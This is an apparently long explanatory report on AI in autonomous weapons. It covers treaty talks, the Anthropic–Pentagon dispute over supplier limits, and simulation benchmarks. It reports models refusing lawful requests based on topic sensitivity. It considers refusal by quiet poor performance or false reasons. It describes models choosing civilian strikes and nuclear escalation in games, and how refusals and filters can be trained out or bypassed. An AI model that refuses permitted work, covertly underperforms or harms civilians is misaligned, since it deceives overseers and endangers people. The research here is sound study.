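| Traceability | An army would not have to keep a trail from each strike back to the reports, tool calls and approvals behind it |
| Ethical considerations | The text would not ask commanders to consider sparing a lawful target, such as a column of exhausted conscripts in retreat |
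| Human review of targets identified by AI | The agent could send its own list to the drones if the commander's earlier, general order counted as sufficient judgment |
| Design and development | The rules would apply to the army that uses the agent, but not to the company that decides whether the agent can edit its own logs |
| International law in general, now only humanitarian law | The text would no longer refer to human rights law, which is stricter about killing and would matter most if police forces bought such weapons |

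The value of requiring human review, which sounds like the greatest loss, would have depended on the wording. If 20 seconds per name counted as a review, the rule would have stopped very little. Traceability would probably have been the easiest requirement to meet, because an agent works by writing text and calling tools, and ordinary software can record each step in a log the agent cannot change.

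Explainability would have been the hardest requirement. A strict version might have barred large language models from selecting targets, while a loose one might have accepted any explanation the model wrote. The American position is a little odd, since the Pentagon's own directive contains a similar, if qualified, requirement. However, the Pentagon can rewrite its directive, which it could not do with a treaty. According to the chair, some delegations also objected that the disputed terms were not agreed language in the law of war.

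The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit would cover some of what the deleted words covered. But a government could argue that a tight boundary and a short deadline make the effects predictable enough, even if nobody knows which vehicles the agent will choose within it. A separate requirement that the weapon itself be predictable would have made this argument harder to make.

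### The Red Cross's two tiers

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted more than the July draft offered. Its two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. For the ban on weapons that target people, the ICRC's working paper proposed wording that covers any weapon that is triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" or that has a target profile representing a person.

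The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded or people who are surrendering. It also worries that police forces or criminals might obtain the weapons after a war.

The ICRC would allow the restricted weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object, but other objects are lawful targets only because of their location, use or intended purpose, which can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that an army uses to carry troops and then returns to civilian use. A drone that still has the bus on its target list would then be attacking a civilian object.

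This restriction would affect language-model agents more than it would affect older software. An image classifier can already recognise tanks, so a language model is useful mainly because it can infer from scattered reports that four ordinary lorries are carrying ammunition. Those lorries are targets only because of their use, so the agent could point them out to an officer but could not attack them by itself. The rule would also have excluded the propane tanks that were probably the Molniya drone's target in Zaporizhzhia.

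Armed forces would be unable to carry out some lawful attacks unless a person selected each target over a working radio link. This would particularly affect attacks on supply lines, where an enemy can hide ammunition in civilian vehicles.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told delegates in September that international law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for more prohibitions or restrictions. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form it should take. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in March.

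The Russian and American position has some merit. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented, while a detailed treaty on autonomy could soon be out of date. A new treaty would also be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software will wait for an operator's approval before attacking. Landmines are easier to check because inspectors can count them in a warehouse.

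But governments can interpret general rules in incompatible ways. For example, if a commander gives the order to destroy any launcher in the valley and refugees may drive through before the deadline, different governments' lawyers could disagree about whether the commander has taken all feasible precautions. No existing rule deals expressly with the case. Austria warned in September about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

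A treaty that required "context-appropriate" judgment would not settle the case either, because both governments would claim to have exercised it. The ICRC's more specific rules would settle at least part of it, because they would allow launchers as a type of target but forbid the drones to hunt crew members who are on foot. There is therefore a much stronger argument for new, specific prohibitions than for a document that repeats the general principles.

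### The November conference

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh began in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, the Associated Press reported on WFTV. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian, they wanted a binding treaty within one year. The United States instead proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines, according to the NPR report *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* on WGCU.

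A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors.

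By his account, a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. By Friday afternoon, the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. During the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

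The members agreed to this version on November 21. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument by consensus, and that it may also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold thinks that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because each can veto any later step towards binding rules. Both are right, since a binding protocol is still possible but the members must reach consensus on the instrument's contents and then on its legal status, and a single objection at either point would block it.

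Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, says that diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but thought the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept.

Press accounts conflict on what some European governments wanted. NPR listed France, Germany and Italy among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3 put France, Germany and Britain among the countries that opposed a new binding law. The governments' statements in September were more cautious than either account. The French delegate said that the experts' text was not a treaty but contained elements that could form an instrument. Britain wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support" and did not call for a treaty. Austria explicitly asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Türkiye said the group's work should not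 be a step towards a binding instrument. The reports on Germany remain contradictory. A government can support talks with a deadline and still prefer a non-binding result, which may partly explain the conflicting reports.

Presidents Trump and Xi also met that week. According to Antena 3, the United States said that they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The report quotes neither president and mentions no commitment, so it does not show that they agreed on anything. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Antena 3 also reported that China was among the countries at the Geneva conference that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

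### A treaty outside the convention

For states that want a treaty sooner, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which any member can propose a new protocol. If a majority (currently at least 65 members) agrees, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. Seventy members supported negotiations in September. But under Article 8, such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus, so opponents could demand consensus again.

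Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. When talks in Geneva produced only limited restrictions, a group of countries negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines elsewhere and signed it in 1997. States took a similar route to ban cluster munitions in 2008. The United States did not ratify the mine ban, but NPR notes that over time it stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty can therefore influence countries that never join it. It could also require its members to stop their companies from supplying components for banned weapons.

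The comparison with landmines is also discouraging in some ways. Many armies had decided they could manage without anti-personnel mines, whereas jamming makes autonomous drones more valuable every year. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, and a government that gave up autonomous drones could face the same pressure. In November, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it would face this pressure immediately because it would have to obey the rules while fighting an enemy that had probably not signed.

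A third possibility is the General Assembly, where a few opponents could not block a text. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quoted. Fewer states would probably join a treaty, because a vote for negotiations does not oblige a government to give up any weapon.

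## Limits set by the companies that supply the models

Companies that build language models can already refuse to sell them for some purposes while governments negotiate over a treaty. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and the government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Two courts have since ruled on the dispute, and their rulings and the evidence behind them show that a supplier has little control over its model once an armed force has it.

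### What a supplier still controls after delivery

A supplier can restrict military use through its contract, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It can run filters, separate programs that check the model's input and output and can block either. It can also decide where the model runs, for example only in data centres, not on drones, and monitor how customers use it.

How well these measures work depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. If the weights are open, anyone can download them.

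| Measure | Supplier runs the model in a data centre | Model runs on a closed military network | Weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier can look for violations and cut off access | The terms still apply, but the supplier has to trust the customer | A licence can forbid some uses, but the supplier may not know who the users are |
| Trained refusals | They work | They work unless someone with the weights retrains the model | They work until a user trains them out |
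| Filters | The supplier can run and update them | They work only if the customer keeps them on | Users can leave them out |
| Choice of site | The model stays off the drone, but it can still send the drone orders | The customer decides | The user decides |
| Monitoring | The supplier can see at least some use | Only the customer can see the use | None |

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so they remain when the model is copied to another computer, but further training can remove them. An armed force that wants a model without refusals can therefore retrain an open-weight model and ignore its licence. Supplier limits mainly restrain armed forces that want the best closed models and are willing to abide by a contract.

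According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Its military usage policy is only a contractual limit. If an officer told Claude Gov to direct drones against any launcher in a valley, Anthropic would have no direct way to find out.

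### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

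That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged draft wording for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude.

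Michael later said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to a limit. He also objected to a comment an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record, submitted by Anthropic, identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

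On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the language. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

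Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The war with Iran began the following day, and Claude was still part of Maven.

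Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here", though he had described the company as a hostile party in a memorandum two days earlier.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. The older one concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers actions by "any person". Anthropic challenged the designation under the older law in San Francisco and the designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

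On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the first designation but delayed her order for seven days so the government could appeal. *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that she said the government was free not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for its public criticism. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

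Lin went further in her final ruling on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond first, and acted outside the older procurement law. The government's main technical argument, set out in Michael's memorandum, was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the evidence had shown that the company had no access to deployed models, and government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

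On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product in a way that affects how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain uses, and that its "noble intentions" do not matter under the law. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

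The rulings can coexist because they apply different laws, but the second could affect every supplier. Nearly all developers train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude any of these developers whenever it reasonably concludes that the refusals endanger its operations. Seventeen former security officials warned the court that companies will stop adding safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

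Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The two sides had announced no settlement by then. Lin's injunction against the first designation is now permanent, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in her court. As MeriTalk described in April, defence contractors still may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies can still work with Anthropic.

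Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That list is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court rulings. RedState, however, wrote that Anthropic had permitted weapons development. Michael may have been describing the company's commercial terms, or terms from another stage of the talks.

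### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes parts of the contract and lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines.

The contract itself is weaker. It allows "all lawful purposes" and prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither a US statute nor the Pentagon's directive requires human control for every autonomous weapon. If officials approved the order about the valley under that directive, the clause might not prevent an OpenAI model from carrying it out.

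OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later, looser policy would not change what it permits. Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that this reading appears to be wrong, citing the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and a standard treatise on contract law. The wording gives them some support, because the contract cites the 2023 version of the directive by date in a sentence about testing but gives no date in the prohibition on directing weapons. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would only preserve a policy that already permits some autonomous weapons.

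OpenAI relies more on technical arrangements. It runs the models in the cloud with its own filters, and employees with security clearances work with the government. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language" (quoted in Urwin, 2026, *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why*). These arrangements give OpenAI a much better chance of noticing a violation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

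However, OpenAI also claims that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device, which is true only of drones that have to work without a radio link. A model in a data centre can direct a drone while the link works, as Gemini and Claude models did in Park and colleagues' tests. The definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the model runs.

Filters also cannot detect how a model's output will be used. A request to "rank these 40 vehicles by military value" looks the same whether an officer will study the list or a program will pass it straight to armed drones. To tell the difference, OpenAI's staff would need to see the systems around the model. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if they discovered a violation. That is a serious threat, but after what happened to Anthropic, a supplier would have to expect retaliation for carrying it out.

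Public information about Google and xAI is less specific. Urwin reports that both companies, like OpenAI, agreed to lift all guardrails for government users in unclassified settings, but he quotes no clause on autonomous weapons from either. Hegseth's order of January 9 applied to every contract for AI services, so any later agreement with either company should contain the phrase "any lawful use" unless officials made an exception. Under that wording, the Pentagon would make decisions about autonomous weapons within the limits of the law.

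### Who should set the limit

Anthropic's main argument against autonomous weapons was that current models are not reliable enough. Independent evidence, such as the many failed flights in Park and colleagues' benchmark, supports this. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers on the Pentagon's side argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. They meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason not to let such a model select targets.

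The reliability argument will weaken if models improve, so a supplier that relies on it should specify what test results would change its position. The argument also covers only part of the problem. Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare still allowed Claude to be used to help prepare target lists for officers to approve, and the error at Minab was in a target record. The Pentagon's directive has no category called "lethal autonomous warfare", so it is unclear whether the prohibition covers a weapon that an operator monitors and can stop.

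The government argues that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote after the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the second designation (quoted by MeriTalk). Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A company may also change its terms for commercial reasons, and if most of an army's software depended on one model, those terms would in effect set national defence policy without voters' approval.

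But a company does not take command of the army by declining to sell it something. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and Lin noted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. The government's argument is much stronger against a supplier that expects a phone call during an operation, as Michael said Anthropic did, than against one that states a fixed limit before signing a contract. An armed force can plan around a fixed limit by using different software for the prohibited task.

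Neither side has settled whether "lawful" is a strong enough limit. It excludes some uses, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, but the law of war leaves much to the attacker's judgment, and a defense secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's directive. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" is therefore agreeing to any use the customer's lawyers later consider lawful.

Company limits are a poor substitute for clearer law, because they vary between suppliers and disappear when a model's weights are open. They can still be useful while the law is unsettled. Congress could make them less important by passing the Senate's draft requirements for supervision and human judgment, which would apply to every supplier's model and come from elected officials.

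### Whose intent a military model should follow

A military model has several principals: the officer typing the order, the officer's commanders, their government and the company that trained the model. They usually want the same thing. When they don't, the model's training determines whose intent it follows, unless its builders have assigned that decision to another program or a person.

The Pentagon argued for obedience by telling the D.C. Circuit that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe. If soldiers under fire ask an agent to find the mortar that is shelling them, a lecture about violence won't help them. A model shared by many units could also refuse all of them at once, whereas soldiers would probably disagree with one another about whether to refuse.

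Armies do not want unconditional obedience from their soldiers. American soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. This check on unlawful orders often fails. At My Lai in 1968, a few American soldiers refused to shoot Vietnamese villagers, but others killed hundreds of them. Still, a leader who wants a massacre normally needs many people to take part, and any of them may refuse, warn the victims or testify later. With enough drones controlled by a fully obedient agent, the leader might need only a few people.

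Refusing to carry out a massacre differs from refusing a task because of a supplier's policy. A government that has ordered its forces to follow the law of war wants them to reject an order to shoot prisoners, so a model that refuses such an order is following the government's intent over one officer's. When a model refuses a lawful task because its developer dislikes it, the developer's intent prevails over the government's. The D.C. Circuit case concerned this second kind of refusal.

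A model can lack the information it needs to make either judgment. A report may not mention that the "prisoners" it describes are armed men who have just escaped. Conversely, an officer could split an unlawful attack into harmless-looking requests, so that the agent on each drone would receive only an instruction to fly to some coordinates. An orchestrator has access to more of the plan, so its refusal would be better informed.

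The number of lawful orders an agent refuses also matters. Suppose it receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are manifestly unlawful. If it refuses 9 of those 10 and also 2% of the lawful ones, it refuses about 209 orders, and only 4% of those refusals are correct. Officers would soon learn to override it. For most of its refusals to be correct, it would have to refuse fewer than about one lawful order in 1,100.

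It is unclear whether current models come close to this, because the evidence from the Anthropic case consists of individual incidents. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists refusals of requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence, but gives no rate. The incident that the government's lawyers repeatedly cited before Lin took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the appeals court relied on. These incidents therefore reveal little about how often Claude Gov would refuse a lawful military order.

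Before adopting a model, an armed force could test it on several thousand lawful requests written in realistic military language, mixed with some manifestly unlawful ones, and count how often it refuses the lawful requests or complies with the unlawful ones. Military lawyers from outside the unit should label the requests, because the supplier and the commander both have an interest in where the line between lawful and unlawful is drawn. The test should also include unlawful attacks split into small steps, since a model that rejects an openly criminal order may still carry it out piece by piece.

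A model that refuses by quietly doing a bad job, or by giving a false reason for stopping, is dangerous even if refusing is morally right, because the commander can't tell the refusal from a malfunction. It would be safer for the agent to say openly that it will not continue, send the order and its reason to a legal adviser outside the unit, and leave the drones holding fire. Officers could then give a lawful task to another system or a person. The adviser would need the authority to stop an unlawful order, because otherwise officers could reassign that order too.

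## How language models behave in simulated military decisions

Researchers outside the armed forces generally can't test the military versions of language models, so they study other versions in simulated wars. A model plays a commander or a national leader and either picks actions from a list or writes a plan. The researchers count how often it attacks civilians, proposes something unlawful or escalates the conflict. In these simulations, models have chosen to bomb hospitals and threatened to destroy cities, but the results depend heavily on the rules and wording of each game.

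### From escalation to targets

Early studies mostly tested whether models would make a crisis worse. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models play eight nations in simulated crises and scored how far they escalated. Several models tended to escalate, according to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes the same study more cautiously, saying that models and experts differed in how aggressive they were and how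 likely they were to suggest using autonomous weapons.

Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, adapted Rivera and colleagues' code to study which targets language models choose. In the scenario, a fictional country called Oceana launches a surprise air and missile offensive against its neighbour Eastland, and four other countries must decide how to respond. One language model plays all six. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chooses up to three actions from a list and can send messages. A model with separate instructions then summarises the consequences for the next day. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through 30 simulations each, ten in each of three regions.

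Fifteen of the 30 actions on the list are strikes. Five hit military targets, such as an airbase, and five hit dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The other five hit a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential area. The list includes the results of the strikes, for example that the one on the refugee camp causes "extensive civilian harm", so a model could hardly choose that strike by mistake.

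Attacking any of the five civilian targets would violate the rule of distinction. Attacking a bridge may be lawful if the enemy's army uses it and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. As Drinkall points out, the law binds people, not models, so the results show what an officer would approve by accepting a model's choices.

### Four measures of targeting

Drinkall's *civilian target rate* is the number of civilian strikes divided by the number of simulations. The *dual-use target rate* is the same calculation for dual-use strikes. For the other two measures, Drinkall assumes a fixed number of civilian deaths for each type of target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The *mean casualty value* is the average of these numbers over all of a model's dual-use and civilian strikes. For the *maximum casualty value*, Drinkall takes the highest number among those strikes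 in each simulation and averages these maximums across simulations.

If the six countries strike two bridges (10 assumed deaths in total), a railway station (30) and a hospital (210) in one simulation, that simulation has one civilian strike, the hospital, and three dual-use strikes. Its mean casualty value is 250 divided by 4, or 62.5, and its maximum is 210.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Mean casualty value, days 1–4 | Mean casualty value, days 10–14 |
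|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other models to attack a civilian target at least once. It also had the highest maximum casualty value. The models' dual-use rates did not differ significantly.

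The models chose civilian targets less often than chance would predict. Six countries taking three actions a day can make 252 choices in 14 days. If they chose at random from all actions except messages, they would attack about 43 civilian targets, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. The low rates offer an armed force little reassurance, because an officer who knowingly bombed a hospital once in 252 decisions would be a war criminal.

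Civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 attacked civilian targets in only 5 of its 30 simulations, but it averaged 0.90 such strikes per simulation overall, so those five contained 27 strikes, an average of more than five each. LLaMA-3.1 also averaged about five in the simulations where it attacked civilians. The models therefore differed much more in how often they began attacking civilians than in how many strikes followed. Retaliation between the countries could explain the clustering, but the totals aren't enough to establish that.

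All three models attacked civilians more often as the simulation went on. LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target on 7% of the early days and 47% of the late ones. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1% to 16%, and Gemini-2.5's from zero to 13%. An agent that behaves well in a single exchange may behave worse after days of fighting. But each prompt also included which of the 14 days it was, so the approaching end of the game may have contributed to the rise.

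The mean casualty value can be misleading by itself. If the countries in the earlier example also bombed 20 more bridges, the assumed deaths would rise from 250 to 350, but the mean would fall from 62.5 to about 15. The assumed deaths are also rough estimates. Drinkall averaged the deaths from three of the deadliest recorded attacks on each type of target between 2015 and 2024. For hospitals, one attack with 471 reported deaths raises the average to 210, while the median is 100. Drinkall recommends using these values only to compare models.

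To measure regional bias, Drinkall changed only the name of the region, from the South China Sea to Eastern Europe or the Middle East. This made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but with ten simulations per model and region, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Gemini-2.5 chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. These differences could reflect bias, or the models may have treated dual-use targets such as bridges and railway stations as less important in a war at sea.

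Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The large gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 supports this, at least for these versions. But the list of options included a refugee camp, which a real staff would not offer its commander. Drinkall also acknowledges that the list may have encouraged aggression because half of its options were strikes, and calls for more tests with different prompts and lists.

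In another respect, the list made the task too easy. At Minab, the database labelled a school as a military site, so a model that never selects "school" from a list could still have recommended that strike.

### Legal compliance in 136 past conflicts

A newer experiment, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had nine models write their own plans for 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. In each scenario, the model acts as a tactical commander facing a legal difficulty, such as human shields or a military target next to a protected building. Experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models used these to judge the plans by majority vote.

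The compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that the model's plans complied with. The identification rate is the share of applicable constraints that appeared in the model's output.

| Model | Scenarios refused | Constraints identified | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
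| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

If a plan has to meet three independent constraints, a model that meets each one 92% of the time will meet all three only 78% of the time. But the scores don't predict how many real strikes would be unlawful, because Li and colleagues built legal difficulties into the scenarios.

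Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The best models erred mostly on difficult judgments about proportionality, while the smallest often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. Models that identified more constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues think most violations happen because the model overlooks a rule. When five of the models reasoned in writing before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

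GPT-5.4 Pro refused the most scenarios, but when it answered, it complied with the law less often than Claude Opus 4.6. The three closed models refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals depend more on whether a topic is sensitive than on legal reasoning. An armed force would find such refusals hard to accept, since even Claude Opus 4.6 refused about one scenario in 12. However, these were commercial models, and Claude Gov might behave differently.

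The ranking of the best models is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also the three judges. Li and colleagues reply that the judges only applied checklists written by human experts. In a check on 27 scenarios, each judge agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time. This level of agreement supports the finding of a wide gap between large and small models. But judges that disagree with experts in 7% to 15% of cases can't reliably separate models that are only three or four points apart.

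Li and colleagues also tested how missing and conflicting information affected the models' plans. They scored the military quality of each plan from 0 to 1, based on its targets, forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of it. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction.

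This result weakens the case for using language models to combine intelligence. Davidovic imagines an agent that sends another drone to look when reports disagree. The models in this experiment seldom showed similar caution, but they had no drone to send and their task was to produce a plan. Replacing correct reports with false ones would also make a human officer's plans worse, and Li and colleagues did not measure by how much.

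### Nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

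In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4 reached it in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

The figures for nuclear use may be too high. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see, and seems to have counted everything from 450 upwards as tactical nuclear use. That range includes a "Strategic Nuclear Threat" at 850 and a "Final Nuclear Warning" at 950, which are threats and not attacks. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the game's random accidents raised it to the maximum.

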